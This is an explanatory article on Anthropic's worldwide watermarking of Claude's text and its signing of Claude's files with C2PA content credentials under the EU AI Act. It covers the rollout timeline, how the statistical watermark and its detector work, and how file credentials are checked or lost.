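# Anthropic's worldwide watermarking of Claude's output under the EU AI Act

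## What Anthropic announced and when it took effect

In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops and sells the Claude family of AI language models, announced that text from new Claude models would carry a watermark. The watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers cannot see and a program can check only with a secret key. Images and some other files that Claude produces would carry a signed note about their origin. Anthropic made the change to comply with the European Union's AI Act, but it applies the marks worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the text watermark to one region.

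Users don't have to switch the watermark on, and it adds no label, extra words or hidden characters to Claude's answers. The price is also unchanged, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A user who copies an answer into an email also copies the watermark's pattern, which may survive some editing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gave an early example of why that might matter. A communications team that asks Claude to clean up or translate a press release written by its own staff could send out a document with an AI signature in it.

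### What the law asks, and of whom

The AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and offers it on the market, as Anthropic does with Claude. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, such as a newspaper that drafts articles with Claude.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content", as quoted by United Nations University, to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. It exempts assistive editing.

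Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the duty to label text does not apply after genuine, documented human review by someone legally responsible for the publication. The watermark does not determine whether the newspaper must label its text. Anthropic tells companies that build Claude into their own products to work out for themselves what Article 50 requires of them.

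### From the Code to the end of the transition

The Act states the marking duty in general terms, and the practical detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (the Code), published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2025 and went through three rounds of consultation. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission says the Code adds no new obligations.

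The Commission and the AI Board, where EU member states are represented, assessed the Code in July. Anthropic signed it the same month as a provider of both AI models and AI systems. Several other large developers also signed, and Anthropic puts the total at around 190 signatories.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before that day had a transition period that ended on 2 December.

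Anthropic first disclosed its plans in an update to its help centre, with no product announcement. Reporters began covering the page around 11 August, more than a week after the law had taken effect. Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) was among the first stories. Writers and users objected within days, and on 14 August Anthropic published a longer explanation as answers to questions it had received. On 1 September it released a new model with the watermark and began rolling out a detection tool, at first to a limited group of organisations (MacRumors, 2026).

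### The first model with the watermark

Press reports from August differ from Anthropic's account of when the marking began. *EU compliance, delivered globally* (Euronews, 2026) gave 2 August as the date Anthropic began watermarking all of Claude's text and files. A day later, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had already begun. But Anthropic's post of 14 August is about "future" Claude models.

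Anthropic's dated release notes show that the post is right. The *Release notes* for the Claude apps list the launch of Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and then no new model until 1 September, when Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out. The *Claude Platform release notes*, which are for software developers, have the same gap, and their 1 September entry records that text from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 carries the watermark. TechSpot also described these two as the first new Claude models to have it. They are one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1 to organisations and individuals in its trusted access programmes.

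Anthropic does not seem to have started earlier by adding the watermark to a model that was already on sale. TechCentral.ie reported on 13 August that the marking did not yet apply to Fable 5, Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, and Anthropic wrote the next day that older models would follow "over the coming months". The August release notes contain no entry about watermarking.

The confusion probably arises because 2 August is a cut-off date for models. Any Claude model launched in the EU on or after that day must mark its output from launch, and none was launched in the first thirty days. Text that Claude wrote in August 2026 therefore almost certainly has no watermark, and checking it with Anthropic's key should find nothing.

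### Tokens, sampling, temperature and the key

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before producing each token, the model gives every candidate a probability. Anthropic's example is the unfinished sentence "The weather today was cold and…". "Sugary" has a very low probability of coming next, while "overcast" and "grey" both have fairly high ones, and for most readers it makes no difference which of those two the model picks.

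Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60%, "grey" 30% and "wet" 10%. (These numbers are invented, and each word here counts as one token.) Sampling means choosing the next token at random according to those probabilities. In effect, the computer draws a number from 1 to 100. A number up to 60 produces "overcast", 61 to 90 produces "grey", and anything higher produces "wet". The chosen token joins the sentence, the model works out new probabilities for the next one, and the computer draws again. This is one reason Claude can answer the same question twice in different words.

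Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more or less varied. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the software squares each probability, which turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. After rescaling, "overcast" has about 78%, "grey" 20% and "wet" 2%. As the temperature falls further, the most likely token's share grows, and at zero the model always picks that token. Developers who use Claude through its programming interface could traditionally set the temperature, along with two related settings, top_p and top_k, which remove unlikely candidates before sampling.

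The key is a secret value that determines the watermark's pattern. An ordinary random number generator would normally choose between "overcast" and "grey", but with a watermark, the key and the few words just before the gap determine the choice. The choice still varies between sentences and looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can test whether the words in a finished text fit the choices the key would have produced. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

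### Files get signed metadata instead

When Claude produces a supported file, such as a PNG or JPG image, Anthropic attaches a Content Credential, a small, cryptographically signed note recording that Claude made or processed the file. The note is stored in the file's metadata, alongside the picture, and leaves the picture unchanged. It follows C2PA, an open industry standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. Euronews and TechSpot both wrote of watermarks in Claude's files as well as in its text, but the files do not get a watermark, and Anthropic calls the Content Credential "very different" from one.

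The two marks are also lost in different ways. A screenshot of an image does not carry its credential, and saving the file in another format can remove it. The text watermark is a pattern in the words themselves, so removing it requires changing enough of them. Any C2PA-aware program can read a file's credential, but checking for the text watermark requires the key. A paragraph copied from a conversation with Claude has only the watermark, while an image file Claude made in the same conversation has only the credential.

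### Which models, products and cloud services carry the marks

In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with the text watermark. Each model is named for its product line. Haiku models are small and cheap, Sonnet models are mid-range, and Opus models are larger. Fable models are the most capable that Anthropic offers to everyone, and each recent Mythos model is the restricted counterpart of a Fable model.

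| Models | Launched | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | from launch |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | from launch |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | from launch |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | from launch |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | from launch |
| Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | before 2 August 2026 | by about 10 November |
| Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | before 2 August 2026 | release note of 3 November |
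| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | before 2 August 2026 | by early December |

Watermarking the older models took most of the autumn. Around 10 November, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still listed only file credentials for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The rollout for Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon service for running AI models, was due to finish on 10 November. Anthropic had not changed its table by mid-November, so the last group in the table above got its watermark in the final weeks of the transition period or very close to the deadline. Sonnet 4.5 was a marginal case because Anthropic had already scheduled its retirement from the Claude API for 30 November.

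Anthropic applies the watermark at the level of the model, so it makes no difference which product the text comes out of. The company lists five:

- Claude, the chat app
- Claude Code, for programming
- Claude Cowork, for longer office tasks
- Claude Tag, which answers people inside the messaging service Slack
- the Claude Platform, the interface (API) through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude

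The change reaches furthest through the API. Another company's customer-service bot or writing app can run on Claude under its own brand, and the text it shows users will carry Anthropic's watermark if the underlying model is on the list.

The same holds for customers who reach Claude through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, except that Opus 3's output is marked only on Anthropic's own services. File credentials are available in fewer places than the text watermark because they exist only where Claude can generate files. Anthropic names its own apps and API (including the version of its platform on Amazon Web Services) and Microsoft Foundry as places where Claude can do this.

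The text coverage has one gap. On Sonnet 4.6 and the five models in the last row of the table, the watermark may not be reliable if a developer sets temperature, top_p or top_k to anything other than the default. At a temperature of zero, for example, the model always takes the likeliest token, so there is no random draw for the watermark key to determine. Fable 5.1 does not have this gap because it returns an error if a request uses a non-default value for any of the three settings, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*.

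## How the text watermark is made and detected

In the earlier example, "The weather today was cold and…", each word counts as one token. Before the model generates the next token, the watermarking software combines the last few tokens, for example "today was cold and", with the secret key. It then produces a seed by running the combination through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The same key and the same four tokens always produce the same seed, but changing the key or any of the tokens produces an unrelated one.

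The software uses the seed to calculate a score for every candidate token. For example, "overcast" might get 1 and "grey" 0 after "today was cold and", and the reverse after "today was damp and". The scores are pseudorandom, which means they look random to anyone without the key, but anyone with the key can calculate them exactly.

The software then favours high-scoring candidates where it would otherwise choose at random. The scores can therefore determine whether "overcast" or "grey" appears, but "sugary" will not appear whatever its score.

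The detector needs only the finished text and the key. At each token, it combines the few tokens before it with the key and recalculates the score. It has to skip the first few tokens of an excerpt because the text before them is missing. High scores turn up more often in Claude's text than in text Claude had nothing to do with, where they turn up about as often as chance predicts.

A simpler method would be to pick the word with an ordinary random number generator, using the seed as input. Raschka explains in the August 2026 lecture *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* that the detector would then have to run the model again on the original prompt to get the model's probabilities at every step. The person checking the text usually doesn't have that prompt. The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model if the scores depend only on the key and the visible words.

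Anthropic compares the watermark to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels the same to them, but someone who sees the full list of moves and knows pi can work out where they came from. The watermark uses a key that only Anthropic has, whereas anyone can look up pi.

Researchers have proposed several rules for using scores to choose a word. Three are relevant to Claude's watermark: an earlier rule it derives from, a competing design that people often confuse with it, and the method Anthropic adapted.

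### Aaronson's scheme

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out his scheme at OpenAI in autumn 2022. He believes it was the first watermark proposed for a large language model (Aaronson, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, blog post, August 2026). He first described it publicly in November 2022, in a talk he later posted online (Aaronson, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*). OpenAI decided not to deploy it and he never wrote a paper about it, but he gave the exact rule in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP.

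Each candidate token has a probability p from the model. The key and the preceding tokens give it a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1. The software picks the candidate with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.55 and "grey" 0.45, and the key gives them r values of 0.5 and 0.6. The score for "overcast" is 0.5^(1/0.55), or about 0.28, and the score for "grey" is 0.6^(1/0.45), or about 0.32, so "grey" is chosen. If both r values had been 0.5, "overcast" would have been chosen, with a score of 0.28 to 0.21. The exponent lowers the scores of unlikely words more. For a word with a probability of 1%, r is raised to the power of 100, so even an r of 0.99 gives a score of only about 0.37.

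The rule also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Picking the largest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(r)/p. If r is random, that value behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens p times a minute on average. When one event happens 0.55 times a minute and another 0.45 times, the more frequent one comes first in exactly 55% of cases, so "overcast" still has a 55% chance of being picked.

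A watermark with this property is non-distortionary, meaning it leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over keys. Aaronson told AXRP that this surprised people, who expected any watermark to reduce the text's quality.

Aaronson's detector checks a text by adding up ln(1/(1−r)) over all its tokens. In unmarked text, the sum averages 1 per token. In marked text, the average depends on how much choice the model had. It is 1.5 when the model chose between two equally likely tokens and about 2.08 when it chose among four. When only one token was possible, the average is still 1, so that token doesn't help distinguish marked text from unmarked text.

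Each r depends on a run of five tokens, the candidate and the four before it. Aaronson described the length of the run as a compromise. With very short runs, the key would favour the same words over and over, which people might notice. With very long ones, changing a single word would spoil the scores of many tokens after it. OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal.

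### Red and green word lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a different approach, in which software uses the previous token to seed a new random split of the model's whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list at every step. The software then steers the model towards green tokens.

In the strict version, the model can never use a red token. This makes detection very easy, because about half the tokens in a person's writing would be red and none of the model's would be. But this rule can also produce bad text. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", and if "Obama" is on the red list, the model has to write something else.

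The softer version adds a fixed amount, δ, to the raw score (logit) that the model gives each green token before it turns the scores into probabilities. With δ = 2, this multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, the probability of "overcast" rises from 55% to 90%. It falls to 14% if the colours are reversed, and stays at 55% if both words are green or both are red. The average over these four equally likely cases is 53.6%.

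The shift from 55% to 53.6% is small, but it remains after averaging over keys, so the red and green lists are distortionary. The effect is easier to see when one word is nearly certain. Suppose the right word has a probability of 99% and the only alternative has 1%. If the right word is red and the other is green, the right word's probability drops to 93%. Averaged over all the colourings, it is 97.7%, so the unlikely word turns up more than twice as often as it would without the watermark.

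The detector counts green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green and a text has T tokens, about T/2 of them should be green by chance. The detector calculates

z = (green tokens − T/2) / (√T / 2)

which measures how far the count is above chance, in standard deviations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which should happen to only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. They tested this on texts of 200 tokens from a small open model, with δ = 2. The texts had 159.5 green tokens on average, against 100 expected by chance, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The ones it missed were mostly passages where the model had little choice, such as text it had memorised.

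### The tournament in SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text picks each token with a knockout tournament, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The software draws a set of candidate tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times. It pairs them up, and the token with the higher score in each pair goes through, with ties broken at random. Every round uses a new set of scores, and the last token left becomes the next one in the text.

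Raschka works through a small tournament with three rounds and eight entries. The probabilities and scores are invented:

| Word | Probability | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Score in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The eight entries are four copies of "grey", two of "overcast" and one each of "gloomy" and "cloudy". In round 1, "cloudy" and "grey" both score 1, and "cloudy" wins the coin toss. "Grey" beats "overcast" 1 to 0. "Overcast" and "gloomy" tie at 0, and "overcast" advances. The last match is between two copies of "grey". In round 2, "grey" beats "cloudy" on a coin toss, and "overcast" beats the other "grey" 1 to 0. In the final, "grey" beats "overcast" 1 to 0, so Claude would write "grey".

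A detector with the key can later recalculate the three scores for "grey" in that position, which are 1, 0 and 1. The simplest detector in the *Nature* paper averages the scores over every token and round. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average higher because winning tokens tend to have high scores. The paper also describes detectors that give some rounds more weight than others, and one, used in the main experiments, that is trained on examples of marked and unmarked text.

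For most of their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues used the four previous tokens as context, 30 rounds, two competitors per match and scores of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Actually running a 30-round tournament would require 2^30 entries, more than a billion, for every token. The software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities. If q is the combined probability of all tokens that score 1 in a round, the round multiplies the probability of each of those tokens by 2 − q and that of every other token by 1 − q. After 30 rounds, the software picks the token with one ordinary random draw.

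On Gemma 7B, a small Google model, 30 rounds raised the time per token by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. The same researchers found that SynthID-Text detected more marked texts than Aaronson's rule did at the same length. Its advantage was largest where the model had less choice.

### A worked example with "overcast" and "grey"

A single round with two words shows why the tournament is non-distortionary and why a detector can still find the watermark. The numbers here illustrate the published method, since Anthropic has not released Claude's settings.

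"Overcast" has a probability of 0.55 and "grey" 0.45. The key gives each word a score of 0 or 1. The software draws two words at random according to their probabilities (it can draw the same word twice) and keeps the one with the higher score.

If "overcast" has a score of 1 and "grey" has 0, "overcast" loses only when both draws are "grey". The probability of that is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, so "overcast" wins with a probability of 0.7975. If the scores are reversed, "overcast" wins only when both draws are "overcast", which has a probability of 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. If the scores are equal, the software picks one of the two draws at random, so "overcast" wins with its original probability of 0.55.

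| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Chance that "overcast" wins | Winner's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7975 | 0.7975 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3025 | 0.6975 |
| **Average** | | **0.55** | **0.624** |

The four combinations are equally likely over all possible keys, so the average chance of "overcast" is exactly 55%. But a particular key can raise the chance of "overcast" after "today was cold and" to almost 80%, or cut it to 30%. Over a longer text the context keeps changing, so the same key makes "overcast" more likely in some places and "grey" more likely in others.

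The exact balance depends on having two draws. With three draws per match, "overcast" would win 54.4% of the time on average, and the winner's average score would rise from 0.624 to 0.686. Dathathri and colleagues call this kind of setting distortionary because it changes the model's probabilities. It also makes the watermark easier to detect, and they offer it for cases where detection matters more than some loss of quality.

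The detector uses the last column of the table. The winning word's score averages about 0.624, compared with 0.5 for a word in unmarked text. The difference arises because the two draws are different words in 49.5% of cases, and the higher of two random scores averages 0.75. When both draws are the same word, the average stays at 0.5.

### Why longer texts are easier to detect

A single score of 1 is almost no evidence of a watermark, since half of all words get that score. But chance variation shrinks as the detector averages more scores. In unmarked text, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 scores and 0.025 for 400.

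The watermark in the example raises the average by about 0.124. A typical marked text is therefore about 2.5 standard deviations above chance after 100 choices like the one between "overcast" and "grey", and about 5 after 400.

A detector needs a cut-off score at or above which it flags a text. A cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations above chance would flag about 1 in 150 unmarked texts by luck. These would be false positives, meaning flagged texts that Claude did not process. A cut-off of 5 would flag fewer than one in two million unmarked texts. The 2.5 cut-off would also miss about half of the marked texts with 100 choices, because 2.5 is their average score, but it would catch more than 99% of those with 400 choices.

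More rounds help too, because each one gives the detector another score for the same word. In this example, the average score in the second round is about 0.608, slightly lower than in the first, because the first round has already narrowed the choice. Over 100 choices, two rounds put a typical marked text about 3.3 standard deviations above chance, compared with 2.5 for one round. Each extra round helps less than the one before, so even 30 rounds can't make detection reliable for a very short text.

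### Why facts and exact code carry little signal

Now suppose one word has a probability of 99% and the alternative has 1%. The two draws differ only about 2% of the time, so the scores rarely affect which word is chosen. The winning word's average score is about 0.505. A marked text of 400 such tokens would be only 0.2 standard deviations above chance, and it would take 62,500 tokens to reach 2.5.

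Entropy measures how much real choice there is among the next tokens. A fair coin toss between two words has an entropy of 1 bit. The choice between "overcast" and "grey" has 0.99 bits, and the near-certain word has 0.08. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where "Mathematica" is the only right answer. AXRP's interview with Aaronson has a more extreme case, a list of the first 200 prime numbers, where the only choices might be in the spacing and formatting.

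Anthropic writes that the watermark "isn't applied" where an exact answer is required, such as after "2 + 2 =". The published method needs no special rule for this. The tournament still runs, but nearly all its entries are "4", so "4" wins. Anthropic may have added a rule that skips such tokens, but it has not published one.

Predictable words also make the watermark in the rest of a text harder to detect. The detector doesn't have the model's probabilities, so it can't identify which words were real choices, and the simplest version counts them all equally. Suppose a text of 400 tokens has 100 choices like the one between "overcast" and "grey", and 300 tokens that were certain. The 300 certain tokens add chance variation but no signal, so the text scores only about 1.2 standard deviations above chance. Reaching 2.5 standard deviations with the same mix would take 1,600 tokens.

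Aaronson told AXRP that he had proved a general version of this for his own scheme. The number of tokens the detector needs grows with 1 divided by the square of the average entropy, so text with a quarter of the entropy needs about 16 times as many tokens. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the acceptable error rate, so reducing errors from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand only doubles the tokens needed.

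Sources disagree about how much entropy code has. Aaronson told a reader that most code should have plenty, because there are many ways to name variables, use spaces or order a sum (c=a+b or c=b+a). Anthropic expects code to carry less of the watermark than other text, with most of it in places like comments. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download, and their detector did little better than chance on code. That supports Anthropic's view, although neither model was Claude.

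The watermark may also be harder to detect in Claude's prose than in the *Nature* experiments. Dathathri and colleagues tested models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards, and they note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word. Training a model on human feedback can make it more certain still. If so, a detector would need more of Claude's text to reach the same confidence, but nobody outside Anthropic has measured how much more.

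### Repeated phrases and repeated questions

The seed depends on the last few tokens, so a repeated phrase produces a repeated seed. If an answer uses "on the other hand" three times, the key favours the same next words each time. This can make the text repetitive and, in bad cases, trap the model in a loop.

SynthID-Text deals with this by keeping a list of the four-token contexts it has already used. When the same four tokens come up again, the software picks the next token without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues call this repeated context masking. In most of their experiments, they cleared the list after each answer.

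Repetition can also cause false positives. If the key happens to favour "Obama" after "Barack", a newspaper profile that uses the full name thirty times would get thirty high scores even though a person wrote it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

Masking also makes SynthID-Text non-distortionary over a whole answer, rather than just one token at a time. This means that, averaged over keys, Claude would be exactly as likely to write any particular answer as it would be without the watermark.

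The promise covers each answer on its own, but not many answers together. If a thousand people ask the same question and the key stays the same, the watermark pushes their answers towards the same words, so the answers become more alike. The effect is strongest in Aaronson's scheme, where the same prompt and key always produce the same text unless the developer mixes in some true randomness. SynthID-Text loses less variety for the same level of detection. Storing contexts from earlier answers reduces the loss further, but then SynthID-Text marks fewer tokens and needs more computing.

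### What Anthropic confirms and what it keeps secret

Anthropic has confirmed little about its version of SynthID-Text. It places the method in the family that began with Aaronson's proposal and says the watermark changes only the source of the randomness. That description rules out the red and green lists, which change the probabilities themselves. It also fits a tournament with two competitors per match much better than one with three or more, but Anthropic has not stated how many it uses.

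Several other settings are secret. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) lists the length of the context, how keys change over time and the rules for repeated contexts. Nemecek and colleagues add the watermark's strength, any entropy level below which it switches off, and the detector's calibration. The four tokens and 30 rounds in the *Nature* paper are settings from an experiment, and Claude's could be different.

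Many companies make large models faster by having a small model suggest the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Dathathri and colleagues describe two ways to combine this technique with the watermark. One keeps the watermark at full strength but can slow the model down, and the other keeps the speed but can make the watermark harder to detect. Anthropic has not disclosed whether Claude uses either.

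A company has good reason to keep the key itself secret. Aaronson told AXRP that anyone with the key could keep editing a text until the detector stopped flagging it. They could also write something offensive, add the watermark and blame the company. These arguments apply less clearly to settings such as the number of rounds, because nobody could calculate the scores from them without the key.

Desyatirikov tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. The audit began in September 2026 with a published test in which a model must repeat a sentence containing a number and then choose one of four words. If a watermark is present, changing the number should change which word the model prefers. Ten versions of the test on Fable 5.1 found no sign of a watermark, although Anthropic states that it watermarks the model's text.

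Repeated context masking is one possible explanation. The test puts the number in the prompt, and Claude's software might count everything in the prompt as already used, which would turn off the watermark where the test checks for it. Desyatirikov built a version of SynthID-Text that works this way, and the test failed on it too. It is not known whether Claude's software does the same.

A redesigned test avoided the problem by making the model assemble the number itself. Fable 5.1 had to copy a forty-digit number without the spaces between its digits, then choose plums, limes, dates or kiwis. Only the last digit varied. On Fable 5.1, changing it moved the probability of the preferred fruit by up to 57 percentage points. The figures were 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, neither of which had a text watermark at the time.

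Desyatirikov counts this result as inconclusive, although it looks like a watermark. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused more often for some digits than for others, which broke a rule Desyatirikov set before collecting the data. After Anthropic began marking its older models, one of the two comparison models developed a shift of the same size and pattern, with no refusals. That makes a watermark the more likely explanation. However, a small open model with no watermark showed a shift of 59 points in a similar test, so a large shift can also come from a model's normal output patterns.

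## How images and other files are marked

The Content Credential that Anthropic attaches to Claude's files follows a public standard maintained by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit hosted by the Linux Foundation.

The standard works with most common file types, including PNG and JPEG images, MP4 video, MP3 audio, PDFs and Office documents, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). Anthropic gives PNG, JPG and SVG (a drawing format) as examples of the types Claude marks, and provides more detail on its help centre page *Content Credentials on generated files*. United Nations University points out that Claude doesn't generate audio or video itself, so Anthropic has fewer kinds of content to mark than Google does.

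### The record of origin

Suppose a user gives Claude a spreadsheet and asks for a bar chart. Claude writes a program that draws the chart and saves it as a PNG. The program's code may contain some of the text watermark, but the picture is made of coloured pixels, so the watermark doesn't carry over to it. Anthropic's software attaches a Content Credential to the file instead.

A credential has three parts: assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are individual statements about the file. The claim ties them together, and the signature makes any later change to them detectable.

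One assertion that every credential must have lists what happened to the file. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives sample records for a file that an AI system created from scratch and for an existing file that it changed. Adapted to Claude, they might look like this, although Anthropic's own records may differ:

| | New bar chart | User's photo, brightened by Claude |
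|---|---|---|
| First action | created | opened, with a reference to the original photo |
| Next action | none | edited |
| Time | 2 December 2026, 14:30 | 2 December 2026, 14:30 |
| Software | Claude | Claude |
| Source type | made entirely by an AI model | existing material that an AI model corrected or enhanced |

The standard can record much more, including the name of the model, the user's prompt and any reference images. Anthropic's credential doesn't identify the user or the author of the underlying content. The European Commission's Code encourages companies to add the name of the AI system, the company and the time, but to leave out anything sensitive for privacy or business reasons.

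### The hash that ties the record to the file

A second required assertion contains a hash of the file. Without it, someone could move the record from the chart to any other picture. A hash function, like the one in the text watermark but without a key, turns the file's whole contents into one short value. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character value whether the file is a small icon or a large photo.

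Changing a single pixel of the chart produces a completely different SHA-256 hash. Nobody can reconstruct the picture from its hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second picture with the same hash. The calculation leaves out the part of the file that holds the credential, because adding the credential would otherwise change the hash.

### The signature and the certificate

The hash alone wouldn't stop a forger, who could change the chart, calculate a new hash and write a new record. The signature prevents this by using a pair of keys. The signer produces the signature with a private key that no one else has. Anyone can see the public key, which can confirm the signature but can't produce one.

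Files are easier to check than text, mainly because Anthropic can let everyone check its signature on a Content Credential without letting anyone else sign as Anthropic. By contrast, it has to keep the key to the text watermark secret.

An outside company, called a certificate authority, issues a certificate that connects the public key to a named organisation. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate (X.509) to confirm that a website is genuine, and signed PDFs have used it for more than 20 years.

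Certificates expire, and an authority can withdraw one early, for example if the private key is stolen. The signer can therefore add a time-stamp from an independent service, which confirms that the file and its credential existed at a particular time. A checking tool can then accept an old signature if the certificate was valid at that time.

### What a checking tool verifies

The user emails the chart to a colleague, who wants to know where it came from and opens the file in a C2PA checking tool. The tool goes through four steps:

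1. It looks for a Content Credential in the file.
2. It recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the one in the credential.
3. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature.
4. It checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list and was good at the time of signing.

C2PA distinguishes two positive results when a tool checks a file. "Valid" means the credential and the file are intact, but the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means the signer is also on the list. If the file has no credential, the tool reports that it found none.

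The list is still fairly new. C2PA opened its conformance programme, which tests products and certificate authorities, in June 2025, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026. Other products can still write credentials, but some checking tools may not recognise those credentials.

The steps catch the two simplest forgeries. If someone copied Claude's credential from the chart into a real news photo, the photo would fail step 2 because its hash is different. They could instead write their own credential stating that Claude made the photo, but they would have to sign it with their own key, and the certificate wouldn't name Anthropic. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases all decisions about trust on the signer's identity.

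None of the steps tests whether the content is true. If the spreadsheet had the wrong sales figures, the chart would be wrong and its credential would still pass. C2PA states that a credential can be used to check who signed the recorded history and whether someone has tampered with it, but not whether that history is true.

### The Claude Content Checker

Anthropic has its own free tool, the Claude Content Checker. When the colleague drops the chart onto the tool's web page, the tool reads the credential in the browser, so the file never leaves the colleague's computer. If the credential points to Claude, the tool reports that Claude may have made or processed the file (Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*). The tool doesn't check text.

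The Code requires a free detector of this kind. It must be open to the public if the public may see the content. Only the detector for free-form text may have restricted access. A general C2PA tool may show more than Anthropic's checker. The public tool that C2PA recommends shows who signed the file, when, and with which software.

"Made or processed" covers both files Claude created and files it only processed. If a photographer asks Claude to convert a picture to PNG, the new file can carry a Claude credential even though the photographer made everything in the picture. Anthropic gives file conversion as an example of how someone else's content can end up with Claude's mark.

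The C2PA standard can distinguish new files, whose records start with "created", from existing ones, whose records start with "opened". But the Content Checker shows the same wording for both, so a picture editor who relied on that result alone couldn't tell whether Claude had invented the scene or just changed the file format.

The photo may also have had a credential from the camera. The Code requires companies to keep existing metadata where technically feasible, unless they have a legitimate reason to change it. In a C2PA record, the camera's credential can become part of the new file's history, so a checker could show both the original photo and Claude's changes.

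### How a file loses its credential

Most people who remove a credential don't intend to. A screenshot copies only the pixels on the screen into a new file, so it leaves out the metadata. A program that converts a PNG to a JPG compresses the picture again and saves it in a new file, often without the old metadata.

Copying the old credential into the new file wouldn't solve this. The JPG has different contents, so its hash wouldn't match the one in the credential. The program would have to support the standard and sign a new record that refers to the old one.

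| What someone does with the chart | What a checking tool finds |
|---|---|
| Emails the original file as an attachment | Claude's credential, intact |
| Crops it in a program that supports Content Credentials | a new record of the crop, with Claude's record in the history |
| Edits it in a program that keeps the old credential but doesn't update it | a credential that doesn't match the file |
| Converts it in a program that drops metadata | no credential |
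| Takes a screenshot | no credential |

A picture easily loses its credential when copied, unlike text, which keeps its watermark. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence about where a picture came from. A picture without one could be a photo from an old camera, the output of an AI system that doesn't use the standard, or a screenshot of a chart Claude made. Credentials are also easy to remove deliberately. The Code requires companies to forbid this in their terms or documentation, with exceptions such as security research, but acknowledges that they can't guarantee compliance.

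### The Code requires two marks for images

Because metadata can be lost, the Code requires at least two layers of marking for images, audio, video and "containerised text". The first is digitally signed metadata, and the second is an invisible watermark in the content itself. The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news photos, writes that it is the only technology that fits the description of the metadata layer.

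An image watermark changes the picture in ways that a viewer can't see but a detector can find. A screenshot copies these changes. But watermarks hold very little data, and an attacker can sometimes remove or fake them. A signed record is detailed and hard to forge but easy to lose, so the two methods complement each other.

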